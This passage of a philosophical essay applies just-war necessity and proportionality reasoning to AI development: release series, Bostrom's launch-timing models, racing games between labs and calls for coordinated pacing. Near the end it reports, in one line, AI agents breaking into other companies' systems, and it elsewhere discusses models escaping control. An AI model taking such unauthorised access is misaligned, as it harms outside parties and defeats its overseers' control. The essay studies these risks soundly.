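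For builders of AI, the more important question is how a threat's distance in time affects whether a dangerous act is necessary. A distant threat usually leaves more options, including some that nobody has thought of yet. It is also harder to estimate. A forecast of a war in 20 years depends on governments that don't yet exist, and the chance that a new technology would prevent that war is harder still to estimate. The extra options and the uncertainty are both reasons to wait before doing anything dangerous.

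But some protection takes so long to build that work must begin well before the danger is close. Suppose a government expects a dangerous new disease in 20 years. It would need 12 years to build general AI and put it to use against the disease, or five years to build enough vaccine factories. To have general AI ready in time, it would have to start by year 8. A rule that made it wait until the disease was imminent would leave too little time to build general AI, just as it would leave the captive to die.

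To justify starting on general AI on the grounds that time is short, the government would have to show that it has reached the last point at which starting would still work, or is so close to it that waiting would be reckless. That isn't true in year 3, when it could still wait five years and learn more. The government would also have to show that no safer action would do as well, including actions it could take after year 8. It could start on the vaccine factories, for example, as late as year 15. People who say it's now or never for AI often consider only the deadline for AI and not the deadlines for the alternatives.

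A project can also have more than one deadline. If the first seven of the 12 years went into harmless research on how to control the system, the government would have to begin that research by year 8 but could put off the dangerous work until year 15. The need to start early therefore does not by itself justify accepting the risk early. International lawyers disagree about a similar idea, the "last window of opportunity" for striking before an attack. Kevin Jon Heller, whom Roscini cites, denies that it is the law or should be.

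Many dangers have no predictable date. Suppose a catastrophic pandemic has a 0.1% chance of happening in any given year, and general AI would halve that chance. There is then no last point at which building AI would still be effective, because it would be as useful against next decade's pandemics as against this decade's. Waiting adds about 0.05 percentage points of pandemic risk a year, or half a point over ten years. If ten years of safety work would cut the risk from AI itself by more than half a point, the government should wait, at least as far as pandemics are concerned.

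A government may also be to blame for having run out of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the victim who destroyed his taser with one who left his at home, knowing that he would probably be attacked. Daniel Schwartz thinks that shooting the attacker may be unnecessary but still justified as the lesser evil. Jonas Haeg holds that the victim's earlier choice makes no difference if the attacker is culpable, but makes defense harder to justify if he isn't. Haeg's view seems a good guide for a government that neglected vaccines for 15 years and then had only a risky AI system left. The people the AI would endanger are even less responsible for the problem than an innocent attacker, so the government would need a stronger justification than usual. It still would not have to let everyone die of the disease, since the patients didn't neglect the vaccines either.

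### Geoengineering as self-defense

The nearest precedent for using a risky technology against a slow danger comes from the ethics of climate change. *Geoengineering as Defensive War* (Milgrim 2026) argues that climate change is an unjust war against the countries it threatens to destroy, or is enough like one that just war theory should govern the response. Those countries would then have a right to defend themselves. They could do so by spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and lowered temperatures by about half a degree over the following year.

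Milgrim's case for necessity depends on speed. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would take decades, whereas sulphates could have an effect within years, and they are cheap enough for one state or a small group to use alone. The countries most at risk have done little to cause the problem, and the richest countries have been unwilling to do much about it. Milgrim concludes that geoengineering may be the only defense that could slow or stop the harm in time.

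This is an argument from the last effective point, and in some ways it is stronger than the corresponding argument for AI. The harm has already begun, and sulphates from a volcano have cooled the planet before. But speed alone doesn't establish necessity. A threatened country would also have to compare sulphates with sea walls, other ways of adapting, and a smaller or later spraying programme. Sulphates also leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

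The side effects raise a more serious objection. Sulphates would change the weather everywhere and might worsen droughts in some regions. Floods along the Mississippi and a severe drought in the Sahel followed the Pinatubo eruption, although Milgrim acknowledges that nobody can show they wouldn't have happened anyway. Perhaps the largest emitters of carbon dioxide are liable to some harm, though they don't intend to injure anyone, and Ferzan might not call what they do aggression. But farmers in the Sahel are bystanders on any view. If the spraying ruined their harvests, their governments could claim self-defense against the spraying country, which would be making the same claim for the spraying. Milgrim regards such conflicting claims, together with proportionality, as the main difficulties. He thinks just war theory needs revision to deal with them, because just war theorists had in mind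 identifiable enemies and separate conflicts.

General AI would create similar conflicts. If one country built it as protection against a rival, other countries could reasonably regard the project as a threat to themselves and might claim a right to stop it.

Both technologies are also hard to test. Small experiments can show how sulphate particles behave and what they do to ozone, but only full-scale use would reveal their effect on regional climates. Tests of weaker AI systems provide limited evidence about a much stronger one. Sulphate use would be easier to reverse. If the results were bad, the country could stop, and the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, though the warming they had masked would then return quickly. Nobody could count on recalling an AI system that had escaped control, so its developers would need much better evidence of safety before they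 took the risk.

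## Judging single acts or whole programs

AI developers take such risks repeatedly because they release one model after another. Each release may look acceptable even if the whole series does not, so the result of the necessity test can depend on whether it is applied to a single release or to the series. Theorists of war face the same problem in choosing whether to judge a whole war or each attack within it.

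### Wars and the attacks within them

A justified war can include unjustified battles. A war that kills 1,000 civilians and saves 20,000 people may well be proportionate. But if 200 of those civilians died in an assault that made no difference to the outcome, that assault was unnecessary.

It is more puzzling that every attack could pass when the war as a whole fails. In his work on the conduct of war, McMahan explains how traditional just war theory allows this. Its theorists weigh harm to civilians mainly against achieving a just cause when they judge the whole war, but against military advantage when they judge a single attack, and an aggressor can gain military advantage as easily as a defender. McMahan objects that military advantage is only as valuable as the aim it serves, so an advantage for the Nazis could not make up for a single civilian death. He would judge each attack mainly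 by its contribution to a just cause, so few of an aggressor's attacks would pass.

Single acts and whole programs also have different alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a government deciding whether to go to war can compare it with not fighting at all, but someone deciding on one attack within the war can only choose whether to make that attack. Similarly, a manager deciding whether to release a finished AI model can't choose never to have built it, though the company's board can still decide whether to build the next one.

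Some acts achieve nothing unless other acts follow. In *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*, McMahan imagines a thousand killers attacking one woman in rapid succession. Killing the first would gain her only a second or two before the next arrived, so she can save herself only by killing them all. Suppose the killers resemble the careful driver who loses control of her car. McMahan thinks the woman could permissibly kill one such person if he were the only threat, but that killing a thousand to save one life is excessive. He calls this a judgment of "proportionality in the aggregate". It implies that she may not kill even the first, since his death would be useless unless she went on to kill too many.

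An AI programme could have the same structure if its early models mostly added risk and only the last one provided much protection. In that case, building even the first model would be justified only if the whole programme was.

### Continuing after losses

A programme that seemed justified at the start may go badly. *Ending War* (Rodin, 2011) describes a war that would be proportionate if it caused no more than 1,000 deaths. After 500 deaths the army has made little progress, and a new estimate is that victory would require 700 more. The 700 future deaths are within the limit, but the total of 1,200 exceeds it.

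In *Proportionality and Time*, McMahan (2015) calls these two ways of counting harm the Prospective View and the Quota View. The Prospective View counts only future harm, so it permits the army to continue. The Quota View, which Darrel Moellendorf defends, requires the army to stop. McMahan was drawn to the Quota View until Victor Tadros persuaded him that it was mistaken.

His main argument supposes that a woman may kill at most two people to save five from a trolley. She pulls a switch to divert the trolley, but an unforeseeable fault kills two bystanders and leaves the trolley on course. She repairs the switch and can now save the five by sending the trolley towards one other person. The Quota View forbids this, because she would have killed three people in all. Yet a stranger who had repaired the switch would surely be allowed to pull it, and it is hard to see why she may not do the same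 thing with the same result.

Critics reply that the Prospective View could allow a failing war to go on forever, with a new allowance of deaths after each defeat. McMahan answers that a government whose forecasts keep failing is almost certainly incompetent or biased, so its next forecast deserves less trust. Once people discount that forecast enough, continuing the war will no longer look proportionate.

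That answer doesn't help when the odds are known. In Lazar's *Moral Sunk Costs*, a trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever has a 50% chance of stopping it harmlessly. If it fails, the trolley kills one person on a loop of track and comes round again, with a new person on the loop. The Prospective View permits pulling the lever again no matter how many people have died. The Quota View, with a limit of one death, forbids a second pull even if the next person on the loop would lose only a finger. Lazar rejects both results. On his Discount View, each loss weakens the reasons for continuing, but their strength never falls below a minimum.

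Lazar's view fits both intuitions, but the five people have as much to lose after a failed attempt as before it. Also, someone who keeps pulling the lever until it works kills only one person on average, because long runs of bad luck are rare. The Prospective View therefore seems right when the odds are known.

The odds are not known in war or AI development, and Rodin suggests two safeguards that help in such cases. The first is to demand much stronger evidence for a revised estimate, because the original estimate was wrong. If a company said its models could not escape from their test systems and then lost control of one, it should have to meet a higher standard of evidence before it tests the next. The second safeguard applies to the decision to start. A government should go to war only if the cause justifies the expected harm from fighting plus the harm from a possible defeat, because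 avoiding defeat will become a further reason to continue once the war begins.

Even so, finishing a project that was wrong to start can be better than abandoning it. Rodin's *The War Trap* (2015) discusses dilemmas in which an agent may contribute to a project that is unjust as a whole because the remaining part is justified. Fabre (2014) argues that a state fighting an unjust war may gain a justification for continuing, and that a state fighting a just one may have to stop before it has won.

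### Actualism and possibilism

People often decide on a first step without knowing whether they will take the later ones properly. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge the first step by what the agent could do afterwards (possibilism) or by what she would in fact do (actualism).

The standard example, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, is Professor Procrastinate. An editor asks him to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. He could accept and write the review, but if he accepts he will keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting and writing is the best course open to him, while actualists think he should decline, because he would not write the review if he accepted.

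Both views have awkward results. Possibilism implies that the professor should do something that will leave the editor with no review. Under actualism, he can escape a duty by being lazy, much as a state might try to excuse a war by pointing to a worse one it would otherwise fight.

The choice between possibilism and actualism matters when an AI company proposes to build a powerful model and hold it back until testing is complete. Suppose this would reduce the total risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, but building the model and releasing it immediately would increase the risk by 6. A possibilist would tell the company to build the model, because the company could then hold it back. An actualist would first ask how likely the company is to do so. If the chance is 50%, building the model adds 1 point of risk on average, and the chance must be above 60% for building to reduce expected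 risk.

For a regulator, actualism seems clearly better, because the public will live with what the company actually does. The regulator can predict that the company will break its word without excusing it, but the company can't cite its own future recklessness to justify anything. Still, other people, such as new executives, will make many of the company's later decisions, and even a possibilist has to forecast what they will do. The company could make its plan more credible by giving an outside body control over the release before it starts building.

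### Risk across many releases

The same question arises about a series of models. Aaronson said the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would tolerate was 2%. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7, and each new version of Claude, Gemini and other companies' models. After a few dozen releases at that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

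If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. That chance is about 82% after ten releases and first falls below 50% after 35.

The calculation assumes that each release carries the full 2% risk, however well earlier models behaved. If most of the danger came from a single unknown that all the models shared, getting through the first few releases safely would be evidence that later ones were safe too, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But companies usually release a new model because it can do more than the last one, so the good behaviour of earlier models is limited evidence of how the new one will behave.

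If the benefit of each release is protection from other dangers, a developer cannot justify the total risk of 35 releases by showing that each one is worth a 2% risk, because there is only so much danger to remove. If those dangers amount to a 10% risk of catastrophe, at most five releases could each remove 2 percentage points of it. The benefit of cures is limited in the same way, because each disease only needs to be cured once.

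A company could also easily get around a limit on each release by dividing one large and dangerous advance into many small updates, each below the limit. A limit for the whole series would be safer. Keeping the total risk of 35 equally risky releases to 2% would allow each a risk of only about 0.06%.

This doesn't mean that past risks count against the next release. If 34 models have caused no catastrophe, those risks have killed no one, so there are no deaths to count even on the Quota View. A company should consider the total risk at the start, or whenever it decides whether to continue the series. It should include the later risks that its decision makes likely, as in Rodin's requirement for starting a war.

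### Bostrom's models with and without delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how much can depend on which options a model includes. Bostrom's now-or-never model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

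(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the expected gain. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

The next model allows a delay, during which safety work reduces the risk but people continue to die. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

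Take an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. The three options then compare as follows:

| Option | Risk at launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never launch | – | 40 years |
| Launch now | 50% | 700 years |
| Launch after 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years |

Launching now is far better than never launching but worse than waiting. At first, a year of safety work removes about 5 percentage points of risk, while 2.5% of people die during that year. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19%, because another year would then remove too little risk to outweigh the deaths. So on these assumptions, an immediate launch is best at risks up to 97% if the only alternative is never launching, but only up to about 19% if delay is also an option.

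Waiting isn't always better. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is only eight months. If safety work achieves nothing, the limit goes back to 97%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it could be much longer if people lived longer before dying of other causes. For example, if medicine were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would do less harm than waiting ten does now.

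A more detailed model separates building a system from deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, safety tests provide evidence about the risk, and the best choice is a policy of launching when the results are good and waiting when they are bad, rather than a fixed launch date.

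An actualist would ask whether developers would really pause. Bostrom acknowledges that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect what they do, and that no company has a lead of more than a few months in which to pause. Developing quickly without the pause is a different option, and his models don't show that it is better than going slowly throughout.

### Bostrom's limits and Häggström's criticism

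Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He also says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves, because nobody fully controls the timing and an attempt to pause could backfire. For example, a pause might come too early, push the work into secret military projects, or become permanent.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers are a way to avoid responsibility. Politicians may act on the conclusion, which in some versions favours an immediate launch even at a 95% risk, while Bostrom can say he was only working out the implications of one moral view. Häggström also objects that the models measure how long and how well people live but mostly ignore what they want. Häggström himself cares about future generations, and he doubts many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.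 Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent, which Häggström thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population.

The complaint about responsibility is partly unfair, since Bostrom's subtitle says that the paper is about existing people, and philosophers often work out one view at a time. But leaving out future generations matters a great deal. Bostrom mentions that his 2003 work counted them and found that even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely. So the paper shows at most that launching early may be best for people alive today, not that it is necessary all things considered.

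### A need the agent helped to create

Sometimes an act is necessary only because of something the agent did earlier. Suppose a man who wants to kill his rival insults him until the rival draws a knife. The man then shoots him. When he fires, he may have no other way to survive. But if he planned this, the relevant act is provoking and shooting his rival, which he could have avoided by staying at home.

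Rodin's example of a squatter is closer to the case of AI, because the squatter doesn't intend the danger. He is living unlawfully in someone else's house when he knocks over a candle and starts a fire. Normally he ought to leave, but now he has to stay and put the fire out, and his responsibility for it may make this duty stronger. That doesn't make it right for him to have moved in. He also can't justify staying by saying he is expecting an important letter there, since it is his own fault that he would miss it if he left.

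AI developers may now be in a similar position with hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. An attacker with a similar model could use the same abilities to break in.

Strong AI may therefore be necessary for some kinds of defense. A hospital that had no part in creating the threat has good reason to use such AI. But defenders should compare AI with ordinary measures, such as installing updates promptly, before concluding that they need it.

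Even where defenders do need advanced AI, that doesn't show that building it was necessary. Suppose a company's programme adds 4 points to the risk of a disastrous cyberattack, and its defensive tools then remove 3. Once the threat exists, providing the tools is plainly right and may be a duty. But the programme as a whole still adds a point of risk. If the company counts the 3 points as a benefit of the programme, it must also count the 4 as a harm, minus any risk that would have arisen without the programme.

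The duty to defend people with an existing model also doesn't automatically extend to building a stronger one. A stronger model might find more flaws for defenders to repair, but it could also give attackers new abilities once they obtained it or a similar one. If the company can foresee needing yet another model to defend against those attacks, it has to include the later models and their risks when deciding whether to build this one.

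## Whose options count

A company that includes its own later models in the comparison also has to decide what to assume about other companies' models. If rivals will build advanced AI regardless, holding back may protect nobody. If they would hold back too, the safest option may be for all of them to do so, which no company can bring about alone. So the result of the necessity test can depend on whether it covers only the options of the agent choosing or also those of everyone else who could avert the danger.

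### Agent-centred and target-centred necessity

In *Necessity and Other-Defense* (Journal of Philosophy, 2024), Eggert imagines two people who could each stop the same attack. X can do so by inflicting either ten or five units of harm on the attacker, and Y by inflicting three. On the agent-centred conception of necessity, each defender must take the least harmful of their own options. X may therefore inflict five units and Y three, and the condition doesn't settle which of them should act. On the target-centred conception, the aim is to minimize harm to the attacker, whoever inflicts it. Only three units are then permissible, so X must leave the defense to Y.

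Eggert supports the target-centred conception with a variation on the case of the careful driver who loses control of his car. In Conscientious Driver II, a pedestrian can save himself by blowing up the car with a grenade, which would kill the driver. But a rescuer can and will trigger spike strips, which would puncture the tyres and only injure the driver. Neither the pedestrian nor the rescuer has a less harmful option of their own, so both acts pass the agent-centred test. Eggert thinks the pedestrian may not throw the grenade, even though the driver is liable.

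Her main argument is that defensive harm, unlike punishment, serves only to avert a threat, and killing the driver would achieve nothing that the spike strips wouldn't. She adds that what a defender needs to do already depends on circumstances he doesn't control, such as whether he has a weapon or his attacker has a weak knee, and that having a willing rescuer nearby is another.

The same reasoning applies to harming bystanders. In Trap Door III, a villain is about to drop a man into a crocodile swamp. The man could push her away, but she would knock over a bystander, who would lose two toes to a crocodile. That harm would be proportionate, since the man's life is at stake. But a rescuer can push the villain away without harming the bystander, so the man must let the rescuer do it. This case is closer to the AI case than the driver's case is, because the person spared is a bystander.

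One objection is that victims have a special interest in defending themselves. Michael Robillard argues that a victim may use more force than a rescuer would need, because fighting back affirms the victim's honour. Eggert doubts that being rescued damages anyone's honour. She also points out that honour would be a further aim of the defense, so it would be relevant to proportionality and not to the choice of means.

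Target-centred necessity applies only to ways of averting the same threat, so it doesn't settle which of several people a rescuer should save. Suppose she can save only one of two victims, the first by killing his attacker or the second by breaking his attacker's finger. On the wider view that Oberman defends in *Killing and Rescuing*, she must break the finger. Eggert thinks the rescuer may toss a coin, so that both victims have a chance. On Eggert's view, then, a rival's safer way of curing heart disease wouldn't make it unnecessary to build AI against pandemics.

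### Relying on someone else

The pedestrian knows that the rescuer will press the button, but people seldom know what others will do. On Eggert's view, a victim who can't tell whether help is coming may act on the evidence he has.

How long a person under threat must wait for help depends on what is at stake. If a trolley will kill him unless he diverts it, and diverting it will break a bystander's leg, he may divert it even though a slow rescuer will probably stop it in time. If the trolley would only break his legs, and diverting it would break the bystander's foot, he may have to wait and risk the injury, because his legs would heal and he could be compensated. Neither case is much use for judging AI, where acting and waiting both risk deaths, for which the victims cannot be compensated.

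But uncertainty doesn't entitle a defender simply to assume the worst. Eggert suggests that a defender who could get someone else to avert the threat with much less harm may have to try, unless trying would be an unreasonable burden. Suppose country A could stop a rogue state only by an intervention that would kill many innocent people, while country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. If A could persuade B to act, A's intervention may be unnecessary, even though A has no other effective option by itself. Eggert adds in a footnote that defenders may also have a duty to build coalitions and institutions that share their aims.

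Someone who rejects target-centred necessity can accept much of this, because persuading B is something A can do and is therefore one of A's own options. Eggert notes that one could restate her view this way.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Eggert doesn't discuss AI, but AI developers often justify their work by what others would do. Amodei makes the case at length in his November essay. It can be set out as follows:

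1. Many actors can build powerful AI, and stopping them all is infeasible.
2. How dangerous AI is depends on how its builders train it, test it and guard against misuse.
3. A careful company makes its own models safer and leads other companies to take more care.
4. These gains outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up the field.
5. So the overall risk is lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

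Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He expects a careful company to influence other companies through what he calls a "race to the top". The careful company publishes its safety techniques, and competitors copy its practices to attract staff and customers. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

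This is believable, though it comes from an interested party. It shows how one practice might spread, but not how much danger that removes or how much danger the company's success adds. Amodei supports the fourth premise with his own view that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy.

Even if all the premises are true, they only compare having the company with not having it. The company might instead do safety research while staying some way behind the leaders. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

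The first premise is also in tension with the third. If a few remarks from job candidates can change how rivals work, the company can't treat its rivals' conduct as fixed. It has to consider whether it could also persuade them to slow down.

The first premise is itself controversial. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable, and he points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei worries about. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has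 announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Still, one company's plans don't show that its government would refuse a joint halt.

Philosophers have long argued about the excuse that someone else would do the same. In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who could have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the research forward faster. Williams thought that George should accept if only outcomes mattered, but that judging by outcomes alone leaves out the importance of what George himself would be doing.

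Amodei seems to take this point seriously too. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, although others would presumably carry on. His argument is harder to make than George's in one respect. George would do good by working less eagerly than his replacement, but Amodei's company has the most influence when it leads, and leading means doing the dangerous work quickly.

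A developer might reply that if its success spurs rivals to be reckless, the wrongdoing is theirs. Eggert offers some support for this with a case called Arms, in which a villain is about to cut off a man's arms, and if he defends himself, the villain's friends will cut off the arms of five other people. Eggert thinks he may still defend himself because the friends' wrongdoing should count for little against him, though she doesn't argue for this fully. But the developer's whole argument is that it protects people from reckless rivals. Since that argument counts rivals' recklessness in full, the developer can't discount it when its own success is the cause.

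### An invented case with two developers

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, are the only ones able to build general AI. Each can race or hold back, and they agree on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe:

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Alder holds back** | 3% | 7% |
| **Alder races** | 7% | 6% |

The fall in risk from 7% to 6% when both companies race represents the good influence a careful developer might have on its rival. In this example, both companies care only about keeping the risk low.

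If Alder is certain that Birch will race, racing passes the necessity test because it lowers the risk from 7% to 6%. If Alder expects Birch to hold back, racing fails because it would raise the risk from 3% to 7%. Birch is in the same position, so each may race because it expects the other to. Both forecasts would then be correct and both companies would pass the test, but the risk would be 6%, when it would have been 3% if both had held back.

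The excuse requires a good deal of confidence. If *q* is the probability that Birch will race, the expected risk in percentage points is

- 7 − *q* if Alder races, and
- 3 + 4*q* if Alder holds back.

Racing is better only if *q* is above 0.8, so it isn't enough for Alder to believe that Birch will probably race. If Alder thinks there is a 70% chance that Birch will race, it should hold back, because the expected risk is then 5.8%, compared with 6.3% if Alder races.

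These figures also give equal weight to the risk Alder creates and the risk it prevents. Suppose each company is responsible for half of the 6% risk when both race. By racing, Alder creates 3 points of risk and cuts Birch's contribution from 7 points to 3. If a point of risk that Alder imposes on bystanders counts for more than 1⅓ points that it prevents, racing fails the test even when Birch is certain to race. For example, if imposed risk counts double, Alder's 3 points count as 6, which is more than the 4 points it prevents.

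Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' real situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That may be true of their profits, but in this example neither company lowers the risk by racing against a rival that holds back, so their problem is mistrust. A developer that would race even against a restrained rival needs some reason other than the danger the rival poses.

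Eggert's account doesn't quite cover this case. In her examples, one person can avert the threat with less harm and is willing to, but neither Alder nor Birch alone can reduce the risk to 3%. She also says that target-centred necessity constrains individuals and doesn't treat them as a pair. Judging Alder and Birch together therefore goes further than she does.

Derek Parfit gave a reason for taking this further step in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the harm would have happened without it. Alder has a better excuse than either gunman, since racing against Birch does reduce the risk.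 But that excuse depends on Birch's racing, and Birch may be racing only because of Alder.

### A moratorium in each state's own interest

Researchers have used game theory to study when states or companies would race. Roussel and colleagues recount an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which showed how competitors might neglect safety to win and how knowing too much about one another's progress could make this worse. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman later treated the race as a problem of trust instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

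Roussel and colleagues examine whether two self-interested states might each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. The states choose once, at the same time, between racing and pausing. If a state wins by racing, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be equally bad for both states. A state that pauses can still win, and its win carries no risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything if *W* is 1. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*, which can be greater than 1.

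For equally matched states, the appendix's formulas imply that pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e⁻ᴮ) / 0.3 − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(eᴮ − 1) / 0.3 − 1.

*B* measures the head start a state gains by racing. It equals 0.15/σ, where σ represents uncertainty about the technology. The more uncertainty there is, the less racing improves a state's chance of winning. The two formulas give these results for the settings that the paper illustrates:

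| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | *C* at least 1.6 | *C* at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | *C* at least 0.8 | *C* at least 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | *C* at least 0.8 | *C* at least 5.9 |

In the first setting, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they put the ratio above 8.9, both pause without assurance that the other will. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. Alder and Birch are in this middle range.

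States of unequal strength may choose differently. Suppose *C* is 3, the other values are as in the first row, and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state races even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium isn't necessarily against a state's interests, and that it becomes more likely to serve them as governments come to see losing control as worse. They think this is happening, and cite open letters, polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. That evidence is selective, because Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has said it is determined to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race.

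The model also leaves out a good deal, as its creators acknowledge. Real states can respond to each other over time, more than two may be able to compete, and states could continue development with extra safety work instead of either racing or pausing fully. Its assumption that a pause removes all the risk especially favours a moratorium. In the Alder and Birch case, holding back still leaves a 3% risk.

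A model of self-interest can't show what states ought to do, because a state might gain by racing and still impose an unnecessary risk on everyone else. But the model undermines the idea that a rival is bound to race, because the rival's choice depends partly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Good evidence of the danger could therefore change that choice.

### Restraint, conditional restraint and agreement

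If Alder holds back no matter what, it could leave the world with a 7% risk when it could have reduced that to 6%. When harms count equally, it is hard to see why Alder should have to hold back once Birch is practically certain to race. But if Alder races no matter what, it gives up any chance of a 3% risk.

Alder could instead offer to hold back as long as Birch does, and check that Birch keeps its side. If Alder could detect a breach at once and catch up without loss, the risk would be 3% if Birch cooperated and 6% if it didn't, so the offer could only help. If Alder detected a breach late, the delay might raise that 6% to 6.5%. Since racing can't bring the risk below 6%, the offer would still be better if Birch had more than a one in seven chance of cooperating. Reliable ways to check on rivals therefore strengthen the duty to hold back, because they reduce the added risk of trusting a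 rival that cheats.

Eggert's point about influencing others supports a duty to seek such an agreement. Before relying on the forecast that Birch will race, Alder should make a reasonable effort to persuade Birch not to. If Alder has never asked, it can't cite Birch's refusal as its reason for going ahead. The duty has limits, since Birch could use endless negotiations to get ahead. If Birch clearly refuses or breaks its promise, Alder has met this duty and may again compare 6% with 7%.

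Since the summer of 2026, developers have said more about what they would do jointly. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of these companies signed a statement in July. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for the means to coordinate later, not for an immediate slowdown.

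In September, Amodei distinguished what Anthropic would do alone from what would require others to cooperate. The company committed to letting outside evaluators work inside it, with employee-like access, to check whether it kept its promises. Limiting the pace of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could give companies that time without losing their commercial advantage.

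Amodei's November proposals let us measure the difference between acting alone and acting together. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. So he would accept a wait at least four times as long if his rivals had to wait too, a form of conditional restraint.

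On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They still think it imperative to build smarter AI, but they want companies to agree on limits to how far it may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment.

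The heads of two leading companies have both publicly asked for joint limits, so neither can easily claim to be more than 80% sure that the other would race even if offered a deal. None of this proves that either company would keep an agreement. But both have also shown they can slow down alone, at least briefly. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and Axios reports that OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July.

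AI companies can build on existing proposals for an agreement. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* earlier proposed a scheme under which tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger pauses by several developers. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Where the law is the obstacle, a company can fulfil its duty to seek agreement by asking for permission to cooperate, or for a rule that binds everyone.

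A company can also make its own promises easier to believe. In an online discussion of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one commenter took the company to be saying that someone should probably stop it if they could stop everyone. Another replied that the company could take steps towards this alone, such as giving major investors the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years. Because breaking such a promise would cost the company money, it would give rivals more reason to hold back than another essay would.

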